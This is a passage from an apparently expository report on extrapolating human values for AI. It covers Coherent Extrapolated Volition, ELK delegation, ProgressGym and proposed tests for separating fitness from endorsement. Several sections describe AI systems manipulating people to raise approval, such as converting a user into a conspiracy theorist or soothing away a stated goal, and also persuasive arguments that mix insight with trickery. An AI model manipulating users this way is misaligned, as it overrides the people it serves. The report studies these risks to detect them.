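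According to Hopster, this objection largely fails against Street, who claims only that selection shaped our basic tendencies and grants that culture and reflection influenced our full judgements. In an earlier paper, *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (2018), Hopster advises critics of realism to draw on history as well as biology. That makes Morris's account a bigger problem for Huemer than Darwin's, because competition between societies can spread a value within decades without changing anyone's genes.

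Other realists accept that moral truth played no part in human evolution but deny that a match between human values and moral truth would be luck. They argue that if survival is good, and selection made people value what helps them survive, then many of their values will be roughly right. Critics object that this assumes survival is good, which is one of the judgements in doubt. The realist can reply that people also can't check their eyesight without using their eyes. This reply has some force, but a creature that had evolved quite different values and felt just as sure of them could say the same.

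Street's own answer is constructivism, the view that moral truths depend on the people who value things. Roughly, a person ought to do whatever follows from her own values once she corrects her factual mistakes and makes those values consistent. On this view, evolution supplied the values that reflection starts from, and there is no independent moral truth that those values could fail to match. Constructivism is close to the idea of endorsed values.

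The disadvantage is that people who start from different values may reach different conclusions without any of them being mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect present agreement to be a poor guide to whether people would still agree after much more moral reflection, because people have done so little of it so far. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

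One can also reject realism and still believe in moral progress. The philosopher Hanno Sauer's book *Moral Teleology* uses cultural evolution to explain how welcome moral changes came about and argues that realism can't account for them.

### Projecting the trend

Moral trends have reversed before. On Morris's account, tolerance of hierarchy rose when farming replaced foraging and fell again with fossil fuels. For several thousand years, anyone who projected the trend forward would have predicted more kings and forced labour. Someone who did the same in 1900 might have predicted larger empires, but most empires collapsed soon afterwards. A program that learned the direction of moral change from historical texts could make the same kind of mistake.

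Whether the present trend will continue depends on its cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility that liberal values spread because they helped post-industrial economies do well. In that case, the pressure could disappear once AI leaves human labour with no economic value. Another possibility is that countries conformed to one another to make trade easier and war less likely, which gives no reason to expect further improvement. If good arguments changed people's minds, there is more reason to expect the trend to continue, because the arguments will still be good after the economy changes, although people may stop listening to them.

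Even real moral progress can come about in ways that won't help with the next problem. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which farmed animals can't do. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals a year, so cruelty may have increased if animals are counted, even if cruelty to humans has fallen. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar problem with digital minds, which people could design never to complain about their work, even if it was bad for them. A method that had learned about injustice from past movements would probably overlook such minds, because they would never start one.

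## Procedures for extrapolating values, and where selection can enter

Projecting a moral trend forward is one way to estimate what people would value after more reflection. Most proposals start instead from people alive today and work out how their views would develop. Any such procedure needs four parts, and fitness can take the place of endorsement in each:

- *Starting data.* People's present behaviour and opinions are the raw material, and competition has already shaped them.
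- *Update rule.* This determines how views change. A persuasive idea may spread faster than a sound one.
- *Weighting.* This determines how much each view counts. A view may count for more because it has more holders, copies or money behind it.
- *Stopping rule.* Usually the answer is whatever has stopped changing, but views can also stop changing because their holders refuse to listen.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

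The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. Its first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

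The AI would model each living person and estimate how that person's wishes would change under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster. An extra week of thought might show someone a much simpler way to get what they were after.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave that decision out.
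- They had grown up farther together. The AI would model people influencing one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act only where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough, and leave other questions for people to settle later. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess. The first result need not be final, because the extrapolated population could replace the whole procedure with something it preferred.

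Persuasive ideas enter through the fourth condition. Yudkowsky wanted to include the social influences that make people nicer, but he wrote that the procedure "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating". Memetic dynamics are the ways ideas spread from person to person, and his example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The extrapolated people themselves would decide which influences to exclude, but if a catchy idea had already won most of them over, they might see nothing wrong with how it spread. The order of the steps gives some protection, because the AI would find out whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what his desires imply. He could therefore rule out an influence before it affected him, provided he could foresee it.

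The weighting has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote, so a strong, consistent preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent. Strong emotion and settled philosophy would add weight. These traits also help a view spread whether or not it is sound, because passionate people recruit more and people who are certain seldom change their minds. Yudkowsky made these rules optional before he finished the essay, because they would have left his first version too hard to replace.

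A lineage of uploads at least couldn't give its views extra weight by multiplying later, because the AI would start from the people alive at the time, and they would decide whether to include anyone else. But the majority could still abuse its position. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 percent of people care about kindness, and that the other 80 percent vote to let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. He considers this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write in a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everybody. The result would therefore reflect however past competition had shaped the mix of people alive at the start.

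Yudkowsky suggests that the AI estimate how a person would define wisdom if they knew more, then how that wiser person would define it, and so on until the answer stops changing. The process may have several possible outcomes, and the starting point may determine which one it reaches. He doesn't mind this as long as all of them are good. But a closed dogma would also stop changing, perhaps sooner than an open-minded view would.

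Yudkowsky suggests that a *Last Judge* might look at the outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. The judge could still be wrong, because real moral progress can look terrible in advance. He points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The programmers could also introduce selection by rerunning the procedure until it gave an answer they liked, so he would allow them about three attempts, which gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future.

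### Reflective equilibrium

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as combining the possible "reflective equilibria of the whole human species". The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict she revises whichever she trusts less. For example, if she believes that lying is always wrong but also judges that she should lie to a murderer who is looking for her friend, she has to give up one of the two. She reaches equilibrium when nothing is left to revise.

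One person can make her principles and judgements consistent on her own, so no rival can win by recruiting harder or making more copies. But her first judgements come from the society that raised her. One of Morris's farmers, who sincerely believed in obeying kings, might reach perfect consistency and go on obeying kings. That consistency wouldn't show whether he would have kept this value under any upbringing or holds it because kingdoms won wars.

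He would do better if he also had to consider the best arguments for rival views. But someone would have to choose those arguments, and if they chose the ones that had convinced the most people, they would again be selecting for persuasiveness.

### Delegating to future selves

A procedure can let a person do the reflecting and use their conclusion, rather than specify what good reflection consists of. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) precisely defined such a goal. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He later worried that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the hypothetical people in it would live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions.

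A newer version appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. It keeps closer to ordinary life and works roughly as follows:

1. An AI considers its possible actions and predicts what each would do to a person, say Ann, over the next day.
2. Ann questions the AI about these futures and picks the future self that she would most like to hand the decision to. If one of them has missed a meal and another has eaten, she will probably prefer the second.
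3. The AI predicts whom that future self would pick, then whom the next would pick, and so on for a very long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it expects the last delegate to like best.

Ann only has to recognise a slightly wiser version of herself, not judge the distant future, and she may pick someone else if she thinks they would choose better. Her present values still matter a great deal because she uses them to choose the first delegate. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the proposal, one commenter worries about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change them. Such people would presumably pick delegates who felt the same way.

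Small mistakes can also build up. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the decision to someone with subtly corrupted values, and nothing ever corrected the damage, the chance of at least one such mistake in a century would be

$$1 - 0.9999^{36{,}500} \approx 0.97.$$

*Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this kind of risk because people already run it. Whatever Ann does today affects who she will be tomorrow, with or without an AI. This reply is fair if the mistakes are accidental, but weaker if someone is trying to cause them.

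The report's example is a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Ann watches it, and five years later she decides to devote her life to paperclips. She can't spot the manipulation at any step. As a defence, the report proposes comparing many futures that look equally good to Ann today. If only one advertisement in 1,000 would have led her to paperclips, the other 999 of her possible future selves think paperclips are a bad idea, and the AI should side with them.

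This defence can detect an influence that somebody aimed at Ann, because a manipulator has to search for a rare path. It wouldn't detect an idea that spreads easily on its own. Suppose a slogan that no attacker chose is so catchy that it would reach Ann and convince her in 900 of the 1,000 futures. Averaging over the futures would count the slogan as her considered opinion.

Averaging can also lead to the opposite mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a case in which small changes in the air slowly drive people mad, so only the ordinary mixture is safe. Most of the futures would then contain mad people, and the average would favour their conclusions. The paper suggests trusting the average unless there is a good reason not to, such as one set of conditions being much closer to those people are adapted to.

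### Reflecting together

Humanity could do the reflecting itself instead of having an AI predict the result. People would first make themselves safe, then spend a long time, perhaps many generations, deciding what to value before they did anything irreversible. This is often called a *long reflection*. Christiano hopes that AI systems could handle economic and military competition in the meantime, so that success in that competition didn't affect anybody's conclusions.

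He admits that persuasion doesn't fit this plan neatly. People need to talk to learn from each other and settle their disagreements, but each speaker can mislead the others or play on their fears. They may even race to become cleverer to out-argue everyone else. He suggests that groups could think separately for a long time, or agree on rules against manipulation. But groups that separate can't learn from one another, and they may be hostile when they meet again.

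Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He argues that beliefs partly serve to signal things such as loyalty and intelligence, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. In the past, groups with bad standards tended to lose ground to groups with better ones. If a long reflection removed that pressure, there might be nothing to stop the drift, much as Hanson fears for present cultures.

Wei Dai guessed in an exchange with Christiano that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a reduction of about 10 percent from mistakes that the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. None of these figures comes from data, but even the lower ones would make bad deliberation a serious problem.

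A long reflection also makes the weighting harder. If every living adult had one vote, a small sect with very large families, like the one described earlier, could hold half the votes after three centuries without persuading anyone. Society could prevent this by fixing each community's vote share at the start, but people would then disagree about what counts as a community and what happens when someone leaves one.

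Wealth and military power raise the same problem. People have a reason to promise each other fair treatment while they don't know who will win, but the winner no longer has that reason. Christiano suggests that people could isolate themselves from news of the competition until they had reached an agreement. If someone could enforce that isolation, it would keep power from influencing the terms.

### Learning moral trends from text

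Yudkowsky distinguished his proposal from collecting past opinions and extending the trend. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make extending the trend work. They worried that AI trained on present opinions would lock in present moral mistakes, so they wanted it to learn how moral views change.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of that time. The researchers measured each model's values with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions. They tested whether an algorithm that saw the centuries in order could follow changes in values, predict them, or improve them while influencing the simulated people.

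Some of the algorithms extrapolate. Write $\omega_n$ for how strongly the people of century $n$ prefer one answer to another. One rule assumes that the latest change will continue at the same rate:

$$\omega_{n+1} = 2\omega_n - \omega_{n-1}.$$

If the preference was 0.2 in one century and 0.4 in the next, the rule predicts 0.6 and then 0.8. The table gives scores for predicting later values, with higher scores better. It shows the better of two versions of each algorithm, under two common ways of training a model on preferences (RLHF and DPO):

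| | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt each century's values as they come | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped with one training method and slightly hurt with the other. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and found that their historical models reflected past values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that all the models were versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text.

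A bigger problem is that the scoring doesn't measure whether people would endorse a value. An algorithm scores well on prediction if its values resemble those of later centuries, with extra weight on the most distant ones. Qiu and colleagues make no assumption about which direction counts as progress, so that researchers can't build in their own opinions. As a result, a value gets the same score whether it spread by argument or by conquest. In their own data, religious language peaks in the sixteenth century and falls steeply after the seventeenth, so an algorithm that predicted only the rise would have scored well for a time.

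The starting data are selective too. More than 99.9 percent of the collection is in English, and much of it is legal text, which mostly records the rules of whoever had the power to make them. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, proposing that AI could absorb a moral sense from human writing because it reflects evolved moral practices. Such writing could well give an AI a good grasp of ordinary decency, but it also reflects practices that spread for worse reasons.

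Qiu and colleagues also mention that extending a trend can strengthen or weaken moral ideas people already have, but can't produce new ones. They suggest that AI systems could instead help with moral philosophy, which would again raise the question of which arguments win acceptance.

More recent work shows how easily fitness can become the standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who each have a personal AI assistant. The optimal values, $E$, are those that bring the most benefit under the prevailing social conditions. In each round, a person's values move a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the assistant's estimate of those values. The assistant corrects a fraction $\lambda$ of the error in its estimate.

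If conditions change steadily by $v$ per round, the assistant's picture lags behind the person by $v/\lambda$ and holds the person back. When everyone in a group moves together, so that neighbours have no net effect, these equations give a constant gap between people's values and the optimum:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the gap is five times as large as without an assistant. People may not notice, because in the model they keep using an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

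Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt faster, which is sensible if the lagging values are merely outdated. But the optimal values in their model are whichever ones suit present conditions. They write that the model's measure of benefit can stand for "societal fitness", and they do not claim that people ought to hold the highest-scoring values. Someone who used the model to extrapolate values anyway would count an abolitionist in a prosperous slave society as badly adapted.

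### Does debate favour true answers?

Most of these procedures rely at some point on people changing their minds for good reasons, but AI has changed minds in experiments whose results don't depend on it having been right. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, when it knew basic facts such as a person's age and sex, was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time. In another, by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on a policy issue.

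Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. People with firm beliefs therefore still respond to arguments. But the researchers chose which side the AI would argue, and the result doesn't show how well the same method would work for a false claim.

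Testing whether truth has an advantage requires a contest in which one side is right and the other wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models read a story and debate a question about it, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges could not read the story. Human judges picked the correct answer 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without one. AI judges picked it 76 percent of the time with a debate and 48 percent without. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

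This result is the best reason for optimism about the update rule, because judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. However, the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A debate about how much animals matter has no such text to check and no answer key. Even 88 percent accuracy is low for a long chain of reasoning. If ten conclusions each depended on the one before, and each debate independently had that accuracy, all ten would be correct only 28 percent of the time.

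A true view can also win most careful debates and still lose ground overall if sound-bites are common enough, as in Nettle's example. Suppose each careful debate multiplies the odds in the view's favour by 1.2, while each exchange of sound-bites divides them by 1.05. The view then gains ground only if there is at least one careful debate for every 3.7 exchanges of sound-bites.

### When reflection can correct for selection

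Defenders of extrapolation can reply that learning about selection is part of knowing more. A person who discovers that she likes a brand only because of an advertisement can discount the feeling, and a society can reconsider a norm after learning that an army imposed it. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who recoils from an imagined terrible outcome is using a standard that already exists in human minds. The AI would extrapolate that standard too. If people would be horrified to see a catchy idea replace a sound one, their horror would count against that outcome.

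This reply is strong when people can recognise the influence and still have other values from which to criticise it. It fails if the influence has also changed the values they would use to judge it. A group that had come to regard doubt as a sin might learn exactly how it acquired that belief and feel grateful. Yudkowsky reduces this danger by making it easier for extrapolated people to veto an action than to demand one, and by giving less weight to wishes that people today couldn't understand. Both precautions limit the harm from a corrupted result, but they don't reveal the corruption.

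Another defence is that a single AI running the procedure has no competitors. If it models a fixed set of people, gives each a fixed weight, and never copies or drops anyone, the selection term of the Price equation is zero for that population. The modelled people cannot give their views more influence by having children, paying supporters or getting more computing time. This is an advantage over a long reflection among living people, who will go on having children and earning money.

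But ideas can still compete inside a single system. To save time, the AI might generate thousands of arguments and keep those that persuaded the largest number of simulated minds. The arguments would then be selected for persuasiveness, as the sales pitches were in El and Zou's experiment, even though nobody was trying to sell anything. A developer could avoid this by choosing arguments for their accuracy or at random, or by showing everyone the best case for each side.

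The developer may have competitors as well. Careful extrapolation takes time, and a company that fears losing to them may stop it early or start from whatever data it already has. For most companies, that would be a record of what their users clicked on.

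## Tests for whether an extrapolation follows fitness

If a company extrapolated values from its users' clicks, the result could look just like the product of careful reflection. But a developer can rerun the procedure, changing one possible cause at a time to see whether the result changes.

The six tests below are this report's own proposals. They adapt ideas from research on reward models and cultural transmission, and from the philosophical debate over whether a belief's origins can discredit it. None of that work tested an extrapolation procedure, so the tests are untried.

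### Two values with equally good reasons

Suppose half the people in a simulated population care most about beauty and half care most about learning, and the reasons for the two values are equally good. The view that favours beauty spreads 10 percent faster per round, perhaps because pictures travel faster than essays. After $n$ rounds its share is

$$\frac{1.1^n}{1+1.1^n},$$

which reaches 99 percent after 50 rounds, as it did for the agents who didn't value leisure. If the procedure instead gives each original person a fixed and equal weight, the split stays even, because nobody has had a reason to change sides.

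Now add a good argument for learning, which persuades one in fifty of beauty's supporters in each round, with no argument going the other way. After 50 rounds, these shares of the population prefer beauty:

| | Equally good reasons | Better reasons for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty spreads 10% faster | 99% | 77% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 18% |

### Test 1: change how fast a value spreads

The developer runs the procedure twice with the same facts and arguments, but in the second run changes how fast one value copies itself, how much money or running time its supporters have, or how catchy its slogans are. If the result changes, the procedure is following fitness. In the example, removing beauty's advantage lowers its share from 99 to 50 percent, and giving the advantage to learning instead lowers beauty's share to 1 percent.

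Developers already want something similar from reward models, which score another model's answers in place of a human rater. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of a maths solution, whose score shouldn't change if only its length does. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues trained a reward model partly on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question. Neither answer was useful there, so the model learned to score them as a tie instead of preferring the longer or neater one. Their full method raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4 percent. A developer could similarly attach a value's slogans to an unrelated question. If the procedure still favoured that value, the slogans' style would be the likely cause.

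A developer should try boosts of several sizes and repeat the run with different early leads, because one small boost may not reveal the problem. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which separate groups faced the same choice and people could see what others in their group had chosen (*The marginal majority effect*). Suppose people pick the worse of two songs 45 percent of the time when both are equally popular. If moving from just behind to just ahead makes people 20 percentage points more likely to pick a song, they pick the worse one 55 percent of the time once it is barely ahead, so it can stay ahead. If the jump is only 5 points, they pick it 47.5 percent of the time and its lead usually disappears.

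Changing a slogan's catchiness without changing its content is also hard, since a shorter version may drop an important qualification. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to alter one feature at a time, and they accept that the rewrites only approximate this. Popularity can also be evidence. A sensible procedure might give a view more credence if a thousand people reached it independently, so the developer should specify in the input that the extra supporters are copies.

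The test can also miss earlier selection. If competition had already shaped the starting data, changing the copying rates inside the procedure would not remove that influence. The developer would have to vary the data as well, for example by counting each original upload once instead of every copy.

### Test 2: change the reasons

In this test, the developer adds or removes a relevant fact or argument while keeping copying rates and resources fixed. The result of the extrapolation should change. If it doesn't, the procedure may resemble the mother in Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), who would consider her son's actions admirable even if he did the opposite.

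However, a procedure can respond to reasons and still fail the test. When beauty spreads faster, adding the argument for learning lowers beauty's share from 99 to 77 percent. Most of the population still holds the value with the worse reasons, while only 18 percent would under equal weights. The developer should compare how much the argument lowers beauty's share when beauty spreads faster and when the weights are equal.

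A procedure may also respond to bad arguments as readily as to good ones. To check this, the developer can add a false claim or a celebrity's endorsement as a control. If the control changes the result as much as the relevant fact did, the procedure is responding to persuasiveness. If neither changes the result, the value may have such strong support that one more fact shouldn't overturn it.

Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant. Srivastava and colleagues asked a language model to list the features that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. That is reasonable for answers to ordinary questions, but people who disagree about values often disagree about which considerations count. A developer who believed animals' suffering was irrelevant would leave it out of the test.

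### Test 3: split the change

If the developer has a record of who influenced whom, the Price equation can divide each round's change into selection and transmission. A large selection term suggests that the extrapolation follows fitness. When beauty spreads faster and the arguments for beauty and learning are equally good, selection accounts for all of the 49-percentage-point rise in beauty's share. When learning has the better argument, beauty's share still rises by 27 points over the 50 rounds, because selection adds 98 points and persuasion removes 71.

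Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if one makes assumptions about what causes what. Suppose the members of a rich congregation all love choral music, and the congregation grows because it can afford missionaries. The love of music would have a positive selection term even though it did nothing to help the congregation grow.

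Okasha and Otsuka also show that the separate effects of selection and transmission need not add up to the total change, and they don't in the example. Removing beauty's copying advantage lowers its final share by 59 points, from 77 to 18 percent. Removing the argument for learning raises it by 22 points, from 77 to 99 percent. Subtracting 22 from 59 gives 37 points, but the share actually rose by 27, so there is no single correct percentage of the change that selection caused.

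Philosophers and biologists still disagree about how to read the Price equation causally. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) calls Okasha and Otsuka's use of counterfactuals ill-warranted and prefers partial derivatives. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* argues that a causal reading follows from a simple rule for splitting up differences. A developer who can rerun the procedure has an advantage over both sides, because they can remove a cause and see what changes. They should report the reruns alongside the equation.

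A small selection term doesn't show that the procedure is sound either. Nettle describes experiments in which each person hears a story and retells it to exactly one other person. Selection is impossible because everyone has one "descendant", yet within a few retellings the story may barely resemble the original, and it changes in consistent directions. Simulated people who passed arguments along a chain might distort them in the same way. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reports that American liberals and conservatives have both moved towards more liberal views on most moral issues, too quickly for generational replacement to explain it. Differences in births and deaths therefore can't be the main cause, but people could have changed their minds through either conformity or argument.

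### Test 4: forecast the result from fitness alone

One test asks two forecasters to predict the result before the procedure runs. The first receives the starting shares, copying rates, resources and measures of catchiness, but none of the arguments. The second receives only the arguments. If the first does well across many questions and the second does badly, the procedure is probably following fitness. In the example with equally good reasons, the first forecaster would correctly predict 99 percent. When the argument for learning is better, the same forecast is wrong by 22 percentage points.

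*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) does something close to the second forecaster's job for real societies. The researchers used surveys from 94 societies to estimate how opinion had changed on 33 moral questions, such as divorce and the use of soft drugs. They also asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if concerns about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion. This advantage correlated at 0.63 with the change in opinion, so it accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. In the two analyses the researchers planned in advance, the correlations were 0.87 across ten questions and 0.54 across fifteen.

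This is weaker evidence that reasons drive moral change than it first appears. In the researchers' theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty win because they appeal to almost everybody, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to moral conservatives. Broad appeal is part of an argument's fitness, but it doesn't make the argument a sound one. In their mathematical model, conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive and shift only because they hear one side more often. A developer could therefore give the same measurement to either forecaster, and would have to decide what counts as fitness data before seeing the results, and explain why.

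A related check needs no fitness data. If a person can already predict that tomorrow's evidence will make her more confident, she should be more confident today. So a rational reasoner's next change of mind shouldn't be predictable from her present belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test language models for this by fitting the equation

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \epsilon,$$

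where $b$ is the model's stated confidence before and after it reasons about a question, and $\epsilon$ is the leftover error. For an ideal reasoner $M$ is zero. A positive $M$ means that reasoning tends to push confident beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. They found such entrenchment in many models, including on questions from a web forum where people invite others to change their views. Where the right answers were known, more entrenchment went with less accurate predictions.

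A developer who uses language models to simulate people reflecting should probably check for entrenchment first, since entrenched models will mostly return the views they started with. An extrapolation that passes could still follow fitness, because a slogan that raised everybody's confidence by the same 10 points would change $\beta_0$ and leave $M$ at zero.

### Why the final population's approval is no test

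Whether the people at the end of the process approve of the change depends on which value spread, so their approval can't be evidence that the value deserved to spread. After 50 rounds of the first example, 99 percent of them prefer beauty and would presumably approve. If learning had spread faster, 99 percent would have approved of the opposite result.

Kahane quotes a similar point by the philosopher Derek Parfit about attitudes that evolution explains. We would all have such an attitude even if it were unjustified, so the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. Kahane also mentions an example from Tim Mulgan. Most philosophers think that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which could give its user any pleasant experience, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates disagree, but few of them become philosophers, so a poll of philosophers partly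 reflects which students stayed in the subject.

An AI that maximises approval can even change people so that they approve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. After three showings his ratings add up to +100, so an AI that maximises their total will convert him.

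The philosopher Bernard Williams applied the same reasoning to governments. He held that people's acceptance of a government's justification doesn't count if the government's own coercive power produced it (Aytac 2022, *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*). A state that indoctrinates children at school can't cite the adults' loyalty as proof that it is legitimate. Aytac objects that this excludes too much, since people might accept a state because its power over others has become part of their identity, even though nobody coerced them. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of domination, but it doesn't make approval a good test of extrapolation, because the approval would be poor evidence even if nobody had dominated anyone.

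### Test 5: ask the people who started

For a more independent answer, the developer can ask a sample of the original people. The developer shows them the reasons that supposedly changed the simulated people's minds and the best reasons on the other side, then asks which value they now prefer. The developer doesn't reveal which value won, because Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that even a bare majority can sway people's choices. If the original people don't accept the change, something other than the reasons may have caused it. In the first example, they would stay evenly split even though the procedure ended at 99 to 1.

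Carroll and colleagues explain why the preferences a person starts with can't simply be treated as final. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries will satisfy her more than nagging, so it soothes her. Alice ends up happy with her fast food, but her earlier self would have been horrified, and her earlier self seems the better judge. But in another example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when it learned his preferences, even though he might later have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either allowed unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many cases the AI would do nothing.

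A "yes" from the original people is better evidence than a "no". They may refuse because the change was a product of fitness, or because they share a prejudice that would take years to outgrow. Some reasons for a change also depend on experience that a written summary can't supply. The developer can reduce this problem by giving people more time and letting them ask questions, but an afternoon may be too short to explain an argument that took the simulated people a century to work out.

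### Test 6: look where fitness and endorsement disagree

A procedure that follows fitness will still give the right answer whenever the fittest value is also the one people would endorse. Eicher gives a formula that shows how common this can be. If test signals and true values both follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$, the share of beliefs with a good signal and a negative value is

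$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, about 10 percent of cases have a good signal and a negative value, and by symmetry another 10 percent have a bad signal and a positive value. A procedure that looked only at the signal would therefore be right about the other 80 percent. If a developer tried it on 100 ordinary questions, about 80 of them would not show whether it was following the signal or the value. A better test would use cases where fitness and endorsement conflict.

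The developer can build some of these cases. For example, it could simulate a population in which a value with a good argument spreads slowly while a rival with a poor argument spreads fast. The developer would know which value ought to win because it wrote both arguments.

Real disagreements are harder to find, but Strimling and colleagues report a possible one. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour giving immigrants equal rights, yet the odds that a person supported this fell by about a fifth per decade in the analysis using all the data. A procedure that extended the trend would predict still less support, while one that followed those arguments would predict more. The prediction would therefore show whether the procedure was extending a trend, although nobody knows which result people would endorse after reflection.

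That uncertainty is the main weakness of using real cases. To say that a value is fit but not endorsed, the developer must already know what people would endorse, which is what the procedure was supposed to find out. Cases that the developer builds avoid this circularity, but they are much simpler than real moral questions. Goodhart's law is also a risk. If the developer kept adjusting the procedure until it passed, the cases would become one more proxy, so some should stay secret until the end.

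### Hard cases

Cooperation is probably both fit and endorsed. Groups that cooperate often do well, and most people would still want to cooperate after thinking about it. A forecaster with only fitness data could predict cooperation's spread, and its selection term could be large, but neither would count against cooperation. Kahane argues that a belief's origins discredit it only if they leave no room for good reasons to have played a part. He discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or led him to look for good reasons and find them. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* likewise warns that if there are good moral reasons and people sometimes recognise them, a purely scientific explanation of moral belief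 will be as incomplete as a purely scientific explanation of mathematical belief.

The most useful test for cooperation is to rerun the procedure with cooperative people spreading their views more slowly than selfish people. If the procedure still favours cooperation, its support didn't depend on cooperative views spreading faster. If it no longer does, the developer should disregard the original result but not conclude that cooperation is bad. Kahane says that debunking arguments in general can remove the justification for a belief but can't show that the belief is false.

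A deeper problem is that selection also helped to shape people's standards of reflection, including their judgement of which facts are relevant, which arguments are good and which cases are clear. Street's dilemma applies to these standards as much as to the values they assess. Kahane thinks that if evolutionary origins discredit any values, they discredit far more than the people who use the argument intend. So no test can certify that a procedure is free of selection's influence. The tests are better at detecting advantages that a developer can change, such as copying speed, money or running time. Using judges from several moral traditions would make the result depend less on any one tradition, but it wouldn't correct an error they all shared.

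Manipulation is the hardest case to detect because it can look like a response to reasons. If an AI writes the arguments and keeps the most persuasive ones, they might combine insight with trickery, much as capability and deception spread together in Harris's model. Such arguments would change the result when the developer added them, and they might also persuade the original people.

One check is to have the same AI argue for the opposite conclusion to a similar group. If 80 percent of people accept whichever side it argues, their acceptance reflects its skill at persuasion. If 80 percent accept one side and only 30 percent accept the other, the content probably matters, provided the AI tried equally hard both times. The developer can then tell both groups how the AI produced its arguments and ask them again a month later. People who were tricked might change their minds, but this check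 would miss manipulation that still works after the explanation.
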